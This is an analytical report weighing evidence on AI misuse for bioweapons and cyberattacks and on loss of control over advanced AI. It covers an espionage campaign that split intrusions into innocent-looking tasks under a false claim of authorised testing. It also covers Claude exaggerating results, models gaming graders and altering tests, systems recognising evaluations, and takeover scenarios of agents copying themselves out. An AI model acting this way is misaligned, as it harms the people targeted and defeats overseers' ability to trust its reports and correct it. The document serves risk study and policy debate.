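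MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, reported in its *Review of the CB risk determination* for Mythos 5.1 that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May 2026. An old test is still useful for comparing models, but it can only detect the dangers its designers had in mind.

Trained scientists, not just curious beginners, may already have tried to misuse AI. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". It is unclear from this wording whether they intended to make a weapon. But trained scientists are better than novices at spotting wrong answers, so a trial with novices probably understates how much AI could help scientists.

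It was fair to say that claims that the chatbots of 2024 could enable an untrained person to make a biological weapon were overstated. Even the better models of mid-2025 gave beginners no clear advantage at the tasks that mattered most. It is no longer safe to assume that such claims are overstated for current models. Nobody has shown that a novice with a late-2026 model could make a weapon, but the best laboratory evidence against it comes from models that have since been replaced, and the case for concern about trained people has become stronger.

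### From advice to execution

Knowing how to carry out an attack is much closer to being able to do it for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A model that can describe how to break into a network can also issue the commands, read the replies and try again, and the result of each attempt is available immediately.

In 2024, a typical criminal use of AI was to write a message or code for a person to use. By June 2025, Anthropic had found an attacker who used Claude during break-ins, with people directing each stage. That September, it detected a much more automated operation, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

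The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets, then software the group had built divided each attack into small jobs and passed them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each job looked like routine technical work, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were carrying out authorised tests. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

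The operators stepped in for major decisions, such as whether to begin a break-in or what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person then reviewed the results for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the review took 5 to 20 minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, each minute of human attention covered about 20 minutes of Claude's work, so one person could in principle supervise about 20 such jobs at once. In the marginal-risk terms used earlier, the main effect is to increase the number of attempts.

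Security researchers soon criticised the report for leaving out technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers had used, that would have let other defenders check the account and search their own networks. Anthropic did not name the victims or explain how it had identified the group. The figure of 80% to 90% is the company's own estimate of the share of tactical work done by the AI, and it does not measure how important each task was. Scanning a thousand computers may matter less than the one human decision about which to attack. The attackers mostly used standard, freely available security tools, and a government could have hired people to do the same work. Anthropic also sells AI, so it benefits if the public believes that its models are powerful and its monitoring effective.

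These objections weaken the claim that the campaign was entirely new, but they don't show that it was made up, and parts of the report are poor advertising for Claude. Claude often exaggerated its success, offering passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

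### The cases of 2026

The best documented AI-run break-ins of 2026 were accidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents entered real companies' systems during security tests. They are well documented because OpenAI and Anthropic had detailed records of what the agents did. These cases resolve one of the doubts about the espionage report, because they show that AI agents can break into real organisations without a person directing the attack.

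Deliberate attacks are less well documented in public, because victims often stay silent and criminals do not publish their logs. An index of security research lists 37 labels for the people and groups in Anthropic's September 2026 report on the misuse of its models. The labels cover every kind of misuse, so the total is not a count of cyberattacks. Such totals also rise when a company looks harder for misuse.

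In July, Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before it became available to download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a test in which the model had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The network was deliberately weak and the testers had given the model a way in, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform against a well-defended company. But an attacker can run many attempts for little money. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success, provided that the failures do not alert anyone.

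A second test is more worrying because it involved software that millions of people use. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a weakness, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update, and anyone who can read the code can work out what was wrong. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment, published in October, in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have had to click only once. Installing updates promptly, the usual protection, would not have helped because no update was available yet.

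### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same skills to find weaknesses before publishing their software, and a single correction can protect everyone who uses it. The surest method is formal verification, in which an expert writes a mathematical proof that a program has some desirable property. The proof covers every input within stated limits, while an ordinary test tries only particular inputs, perhaps millions of them. Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most programs. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

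Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude produced formal proofs for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). In the process, it found bugs that people had missed for years. A separate program checks every step of each proof and rejects the proof if any step is wrong, so Claude's habit of exaggerating its success does much less harm here. Someone still has to make sure that the proof is about the right property.

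The property in this case was fairly narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors at 239 points where test programs feed data into the libraries. They apply to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of one kind of computer. A library may have other entry points, and a program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing.

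Security specialists call the second problem a logic bug. Suppose an online shop lets any customer read another customer's invoice by changing a number in the web address. Nothing crashes, so a tool that watches for crashes will miss the bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs and found that the simplest worked best. A simple method is as useful to an attacker without specialists as it is to a small software team without them.

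AI helps both attackers and defenders find software weaknesses faster, but so far it has done less to shorten the months that a small hospital may need to install a fix. The balance between attackers and defenders therefore depends heavily on how fast people act on what AI finds.

### Who gets access, and when

One way to help defenders is to let them use the best models first. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a single model in two forms. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Everyone else could use Fable 5, which passed questions on certain dangerous topics to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, though sometimes the requests were harmless. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), any organization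 doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine could apply for the less restricted form.

The advantage lasts only until attackers can download an equally good model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months. The gap can still be wide on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a test based on 41 weaknesses in Chrome, in which Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models but better than the open-weight GLM-5.2.

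Suppose a closed model finds a serious weakness in January and an open-weight model cannot find it until July. If defenders fix the weakness and users install the fix by April, the six-month lead has protected them. If this takes until October, attackers have three months to exploit the weakness. If the lag were three months instead of six, an open-weight model could find the weakness in April, and attackers would have six months.

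Refusals offer little protection once a model is available to download. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or sensitive biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without objecting. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded that it was too late to keep these abilities from malicious users. That seems right over a year or more, but a few months' lead still helps anyone who can fix software quickly.

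Moonshot tried a different approach with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. A user can train a model to stop refusing, but it takes more effort to teach a skill that the model never learned. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

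| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Much of its skill at these tasks probably comes from being good at programming, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so the cuts may not have removed what Kimi K3 had already learned about attacks. An attacker can download DeepSeek's model instead. With that model included, the cuts lowered the best score on this test among the two companies' open models by about five points.

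Calling the risk of AI cyberattacks overstated was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it is wrong now. Claims about AI-run attacks then went beyond the evidence, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no criminal who had succeeded with an open model. Since then, AI agents have broken into real companies, and an open-weight model can turn a published software fix into a working attack for about the price of a laptop. The claim that any beginner can now black out a city still lacks support, since Kimi K3 failed nine times out of ten on a poorly secured network that it was already inside.

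## Loss of control over future systems: the argument and the doubts

Premise 4 concerns a loss of control over AI systems far more capable than today's. This has not happened, so researchers cannot count cases as they can with frauds and break-ins. The argument for expecting such a loss has four steps.

1. AI systems become more capable than people at most work.
2. Training rewards these systems for high scores, not for helpfulness itself.
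3. Companies and governments give them wide access to money, computers and decisions.
4. The systems do something nobody wanted, people fail to correct them, and the failure may be permanent.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn that evidence for one part of such a chain does not automatically support the whole. If someone gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 50% a step it is about 6%, and at 20% it is less than 0.2%. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore disagree widely about the conclusion. The calculation covers only one route, and people might lose control in other ways.

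### Where the argument could break

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will surpass people at most work. They compare AI alone with a person using AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent. They accept that chess programs have surpassed people, because chess rewards fast calculation. But an election depends partly on chance, so a trained forecaster may already be close to the limit of what anyone could predict. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. Chatbots have since moved opinions further than champion debaters did, but participants lose nothing by changing a survey answer, so that result does not settle whether the prediction is right.

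A person with AI does better than AI alone only while the person still contributes something. In advanced chess, people contributed little by about 2007. The rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores suggests that the human contribution is shrinking in other work too.

The worry about training is that the reward hacking already seen in coding models will get worse. Nobody can measure helpfulness directly, so developers reward a score instead. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano fears that models are learning to game their grading. A more capable model can find shortcuts that graders miss, and training then also rewards whatever kept those shortcuts hidden.

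Cheating on a test is very different from seizing power. The usual argument connecting them is that money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system might pursue them as a means to something else. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI need not seek power or resist correction. Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The OpenAI agents that gathered passwords for their group are a small counterexample, though OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards.

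Wide access is easier to foresee, since firms already give agents accounts and passwords to save work. Narayanan and Kapoor think firms will hold back from giving important decisions to poorly controlled AI because its mistakes would be expensive, and they want regulation where that incentive is too weak. However, they leave military AI out of their analysis, and a government that fears a rival might accept more risk. AI companies are another difficult case because their agents write code and run experiments close to the company's own models, so they can gain a great deal of access before any customer has decided whether to trust them.

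If a system went wrong, people could revoke its passwords, cut its power and restore their backups. To prevent this, the system would have to act before people noticed or keep them from agreeing on a response. In a lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said a system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. The public might not know whether AI, a government or a technology company was causing the trouble.

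Confusion of this kind could delay a response, but anyone who predicts a permanent loss of control also has to explain why every later attempt at recovery would fail. People live all over the world in very different conditions, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone. The best explanation is that the system would have copied itself widely and, unlike a flood or an epidemic, would be working against the recovery. That requires a system much more capable than any the public has seen.

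### Christiano's warning

Christiano thinks such a system could arrive soon. He helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, led alignment research at OpenAI, worked on AI safety for the American government and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He opened by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

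Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and that a president who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" over three years if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano hopes that governments will slow development, but considers the risk exceptionally high even if they do.

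Wells claims in his subtitle that AI "will probably kill most of us", which goes further than the passages he quotes. Christiano called it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover. He also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of his audience, but the most likely cause can still be less than 50% likely.

He gave shorter-term figures in *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), where he spoke as a private citizen. He put the chance of a takeover within a year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. Without a slowdown, he put the chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within the year at about one in three. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these last two figures imply that he sees a more than 30% chance of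 a takeover if superintelligence arrives.

The argument starts with AI that does AI research. Each generation would help build the next, improving rapidly until people could no longer control the results. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the scenario as a far larger version of the Hugging Face break-in. A group of agents inside an AI company takes control of it and copies itself to the outside. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the American government.

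Christiano doubts that companies could pause when they saw trouble, because their security is too weak to stop a rival state from stealing the model or the methods behind it and carrying on. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) quotes him as saying "they should stop that right now". Christiano told Patel that better grading should help with the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves as they improve.

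These probabilities are one expert's judgement. They depend on a feedback loop in AI research, which outside reviewers have begun to measure. They also depend on the claim that control would fail during that loop, and there is much less evidence for this.

### Asteroids, nuclear war and paperclips

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further evidence could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on its course, so unless somebody deflected it, the true chance was either zero or 100%. The 2% came from imprecise measurements, and better ones settled the question. More observation probably wouldn't settle a 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade, because the outcome depends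 largely on events and decisions still to come.

Narayanan and Kapoor put misalignment in the same category as a possible asteroid impact, because research could resolve the uncertainty about either. The word "speculative" refers to this kind of uncertainty, not to the size of the risk, and astronomers took a 2% chance of impact seriously enough to keep measuring.

Christiano's estimate depends partly on whether present training methods would produce a controllable superintelligence, a technical question that research might answer. It also depends on whether somebody builds one before the answer is known. Like nuclear war, that depends on the decisions of companies and governments, so his estimate falls if they slow down.

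Narayanan and Kapoor explain their doubts about the danger using a famous thought experiment, the paperclip maximiser. Someone tells an extremely powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible. It works out that power would help, so it takes control of the world's resources and turns them into paperclips, including the resources people need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would have given so much power to a system that takes instructions so literally. It would already have failed at small jobs, as in their example of a robot that steals paperclips from a shop, and its owners would have shut it down and redesigned it. They argue that organisations give a system more responsibility only after it has done less important work reliably.

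Present models usually understand what people mean by a request for paperclips, which is a good answer to the fear that AI will misunderstand an instruction. But a system can interpret a request correctly and still have learned to maximize its score instead of doing what was asked, as coding models do when they alter the tests their code is supposed to pass.

The harder case is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing and early use, then causes harm once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but treat it as an important engineering problem with promising remedies. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, which a fraud investigator cannot do with a suspect, and better AI also helps people detect deception. If a deceptive system goes undetected, it still has to get past bank controls, network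 security and the other defences that stop human criminals.

Even if deception is an engineering problem, engineers may not solve it in time. Narayanan and Kapoor can be relaxed about the timing because they expect important uses of AI to spread slowly. Their forecast extends only as far as a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and they say they do not know what comes after that. Much of Christiano's argument is about systems beyond that point.

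### Whether a good record earns trust

If AI systems have done little harm so far, it is tempting to lower one's estimate of a later takeover. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows when that is right:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if control will fail ÷ chance of the evidence if control will last).

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that control will eventually fail puts the odds at 1 to 9. If eventual failure would have meant a 20% chance of a visible disaster by now, the absence of one multiplies those odds by 0.8 and lowers the estimate to about 8%. But if systems could cause such a disaster only after becoming much more capable, its absence so far is equally likely whether or not control will eventually fail, so the estimate stays at 10%.

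This means that good news doesn't count against premise 4, which is a weakness as well as a strength, because a forecast compatible with any amount of calm is hard to test until it comes true. Forecasts with dates are easier to test. Suppose a person thinks Christiano's forecast of a 50% chance of takeover and a forecast of no risk are equally likely to be right. If companies press on at full speed and no takeover has occurred by late 2029, that person should give Christiano's forecast only a one-in-three chance of having been right.

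The individual steps are also easier to test than the conclusion. Researchers can measure whether more capable models cheat more often. In one such test, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its permitted target, which is mild evidence against the fear. Researchers can also check whether models behave the same way when nothing suggests they are being watched.

The value of gradual trust depends on that last question. A company might give 500 tests to a system that would do something harmful in one of every 100 important tasks. If the system cannot distinguish the tests from real work, its chance of passing them all is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%, so a perfect record is good reason to trust it. If it recognises 98% of the tests and behaves well in those, only the other ten show how it would behave in real work, and it has about a 90% chance of passing. If it recognises every test, it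 will always pass, so a perfect record gives no reason to trust it.

Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can already recognise tests and adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, raised a similar concern in March about the alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Mistaking real conditions for a test matters too, as when Mythos 5 took the real internet for a simulation.

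Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that low-stakes work is real work with real consequences, not a test. If a system keeps a shop's accounts for a year, the owner can check the books. Those checks help catch systems that are careless or cannot hide their faults. They are less useful against a system that distinguishes small stakes from large ones, because it could keep perfect accounts until it controls the payments. Employers manage the same problem with dishonest employees through audits and by requiring two people to approve a large payment. The two-person rule would be weaker with two copies of the same model, because they probably share every weakness, which two employees rarely do.

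### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic publishes its own estimates of the risk from misaligned models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The August rating depends heavily on the claims that Anthropic's models probably cannot do much harm unnoticed and that a severe hidden fault affecting their behaviour in general is very unlikely. If a model did have such a fault, Anthropic thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

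METR's reviewers examined that case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the catastrophic risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions.

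The limited capability of AI systems is a good reason for calm while it lasts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already relied partly on it for reassurance. During a year of rapid progress, the other reasons for reassurance did not become strong enough to replace it.

Two weeks after the October review, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further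 acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Suppose that, at the old speed, models would have taken two years to become so capable that their limits no longer reassured anyone. Nobody knows the real figure, but in this example it would take one year at twice the speed, about 17 months at 1.4 times, and about eight months at 2.9 times. The statement that AI is "only a tool" may be accurate today but stop being true sooner than people assumed when they first made it. A company or a parliament that relies on it should keep checking how old its evidence is.

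METR reached a similar conclusion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's threshold for early warning of AI-driven research. Five days later, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

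Narayanan and Kapoor have an answer to the speed estimate. They argue that most of AI's benefits and risks come from its use, so faster progress in the laboratory need not bring faster change outside it. METR's evidence also came largely from tasks with clear answers, and models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. Their argument is strong for hospitals and banks, which take years to adopt new software, but weaker for an AI company that uses a new model in its own research, because the company can give the model access to its systems without releasing it publicly.

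On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

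The report is evidence of what employees believe, and the public cannot yet compare those beliefs with test results. But it exposes a gap in the argument from gradual trust. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and those models would not have to earn customers' trust. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Even good evidence about public chatbots may therefore describe systems much less advanced than the ones that matter most for premise 4.

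### Sudden takeover and gradual loss of influence

Christiano describes a takeover that people would notice, at least by the end. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this kind of danger decisive risk and distinguishes it from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms from AI build up. In that scenario, weaknesses in important systems multiply and economic and political institutions wear down, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse.

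Narayanan and Kapoor's own concerns are closer to accumulative risk, but they worry about companies and governments pursuing their ordinary interests, while Kasirzadeh's account still relies largely on attackers, such as criminals who exploit weak computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the damage would end or permanently cripple humanity, though they consider it extremely serious.

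People could also lose influence without any collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which institutions hand important decisions to AI, people's real influence declines, and the means of taking the decisions back disappear. For example, a government might use AI to assess disability benefit claims. The system works well, so the office stops training assessors, and the experienced ones retire. Ten years later a new minister wants to decide claims differently, but no one in the office can judge a difficult case or tell whether the system is applying the new policy. The minister could switch the system off, but then a million people would stop receiving money.

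The system in this example has no hidden goal and may have followed every instruction. Neither alignment research nor stronger security would have prevented the outcome. Delegation alone does not make the loss permanent, since the office could train new assessors if it had the time and money. Sienicki and Sienicki would call it permanent disempowerment only if people had lost influence over civilisation's long-term course with no realistic way to regain it, which goes far beyond the loss at one benefits office.

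Gradual loss is easier to test for than a sudden takeover, because it leaves evidence at every stage. The benefits office could have its staff decide a sample of claims without AI each year and record how long they took and how many they got wrong. If the results worsened, the office could start training assessors again while some experienced ones were still there to teach them.

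## Comparing the risks: attention, money and policy

A benefits office that keeps some assessors in practice pays to guard against a loss of control that may never happen. It could spend the same money on catching the false claims it receives now. Governments and charities face this choice on a larger scale, and they need a standard for deciding whether concern about a risk is out of proportion.

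Concern about a risk is proportionate if the attention and money it gets match the good they can do. This depends partly on expected harm, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its chance. It also depends on how much effort can reduce the harm. Nobody budgets to stop the sun from one day making the Earth uninhabitable, for example, because nothing people could buy today would prevent it. Existing effort matters too, since a bank usually gains more from its first fraud investigator than from its hundredth. The last consideration is how sure anyone can be about these three factors.

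The risks can rank differently on these measures. X reduced sexual deepfakes on its platform within days once it decided to act, which shows that effort against that harm can work. A permanent loss of control would be far worse, but Christiano gives each current approach at most an even chance of preventing it on its own.

### A break-even example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has one unit of money to spend. If it spends the unit on present harms, it removes 10 units of harm for certain. If it spends the unit on preventing a loss of control that would cost 1 billion units, it cuts the chance of that loss by one millionth of whatever the chance was. A chance of 1%, for example, would fall to 0.999999%. If p is the original chance, the expected saving is

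p × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000p.

The two choices are equally good when the chance, p, is 1%, because 1,000p is then 10. If the effort works only a tenth as well, the saving falls to 100p and the break-even chance rises to 10%.

Many published estimates lie between or near these two figures. In the contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover within three years at about 50% if development continues at full speed. These estimates are of different events, so the table only illustrates how much the choice of number matters.

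| Chance of the loss | Expected saving per unit spent | Saving if the effort works a tenth as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (Bates) | 16 | 1.6 |
| 5% (median researcher) | 50 | 5 |
| 50% (Christiano) | 500 | 50 |

The government should compare each saving with the 10 units it could remove for certain. At 50%, preventing a loss of control is the better choice in both columns. At 1.6% or 5%, the better choice depends on how well the effort works, which nobody can reliably measure. The size of the loss is also a guess.

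Bates argues that averages mislead when estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more. If nine equally credible models give a risk of 0.1% and a tenth gives 15%, the average is about 1.6%, though the true risk is probably much lower. This is a good reason to publish the whole range of estimates. But the spending decision still depends on the average, because the 15% estimate accounts for nearly all the expected harm.

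### Whether to use such numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on calculations like this. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept probabilities based on past events, as when an insurer counts car accidents, or on known rules, as when a poker player works out the odds from the deck. Neither method is available for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their answers often differ by orders of magnitude. In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they called the result "pseudo-quantification".

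They have other objections that better forecasting would not remove. A policy meant to reduce the risk might increase it. People also disagree about values. Someone who counts all the people who would never be born may regard extinction as almost infinitely bad, and calculations that include an infinite loss give absurd results.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine Noema in 2023, compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, outweighs every ordinary problem. The comparison is a sound objection to treating extinction as infinitely bad, but it does not apply to the invented example, where the loss is finite. If the chance of catastrophe in that example were one in a million, the government would save only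 a thousandth of a unit by spending on that risk, so it should spend its money on present harms instead.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure such as 5% cannot determine policy by itself. But a government that refuses to estimate the chance still has to set a budget, and if it spends nothing on loss of control, it is acting as if the chance were low or the effort useless. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that some restrictions on AI would make a catastrophe more likely, but uncertainty is a reason not to be confident about that either.

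One response, which they recommend, is to pay for better evidence. Suppose the government in the example has 1,000 units to spend and accepts the 5% estimate, but thinks work on loss of control is equally likely to prevent 50 units of harm per unit spent or only 5. The average is 27.5, so without more evidence it should spend everything on that work and expect to prevent 27,500 units of harm. If research could first establish which figure was right, the government would prevent 50 units of harm per unit spent in one case, and in the other it would switch to present harms and prevent 10. That averages 30, so it would be worth spending up to about 83 of the 1,000 units on the research.

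Research rarely gives a clear answer, but some gaps in the evidence look fairly easy to fill. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. The AI Incident Database, for example, takes its cases from news reports, so it mostly contains incidents that journalists found interesting.

### What people worry about

In March 2026, 85% of Americans expected AI content to spread misinformation about the midterms, a view shared across party lines. Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,591 people, with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) reported in September that concern about AI's role in misinformation remained elevated.

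The 85% figure is weak evidence of exaggerated fear, because the Paxton campaign's advertisement alone was enough to prove the respondents right. People can also expect some misleading content without thinking it will decide an election. When Marist Poll asked about the biggest threat to safe and secure elections, 26% chose misleading information of any kind and 33% chose voter fraud. In January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT's release, 35% had chosen misleading information.

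Leaders in business, government and universities seem more worried. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January, ranks 33 risks by how severe such people expect them to be:

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |

The World Economic Forum produced this ranking by asking people in August and September 2025 to score the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, then averaging the scores. It kept 1,302 of 1,564 responses, and 1,105 of the people who gave them scored at least one risk. The ranking therefore reflects the opinions of a selected group and does not measure actual harm. It also covers all misinformation, including what politicians produce without AI.

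Small changes in the survey question greatly changed AI's ranking. When asked which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, only 4% of respondents chose adverse outcomes of AI, which still placed it eighth. When the same people scored the severity of risks over a two-year period, it came thirtieth. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents may have seen harm from AI as distant, or as part of other risks such as misinformation. They also answered almost a year before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

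The surveys found high worry about misinformation, while researchers found small effects in the 2024 elections. But none of these surveys asked people how large an effect they expected, so their results cannot be used to measure how far the worry exceeds the harm. The failed predictions of an AI "Armageddon" are better evidence because they were claims about how large the effect would be.

### What alarm can cost

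Simon and Altay argue that exaggerated fear of AI in elections is itself harmful. It can draw attention away from other uses of AI, such as fake nudes that humiliate women in public life, and from older threats to democracy, such as officials who purge voter rolls or intimidate journalists. It can also lead to bad laws, since a government that hurries to ban AI misinformation may write the ban so broadly that it restricts ordinary political speech.

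Alarm may also reduce trust. If voters believe AI manipulates elections, some may reject a fair result or see no point in voting. Simon and Altay cite a study of the 2024 American election in which four in five people were worried about AI misinformation, and those who followed more news about AI were more worried. The news may have caused the worry, but worried people may also seek out such news.

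An experiment gives more direct evidence about warnings. According to FiftyPlusOne, the foundation of the American political consultants' association put AI disclaimers on both real and fake videos. Voters distrusted a video's content significantly more when it had a disclaimer. That is useful if the video is fake, but a mistaken label could discredit a real one.

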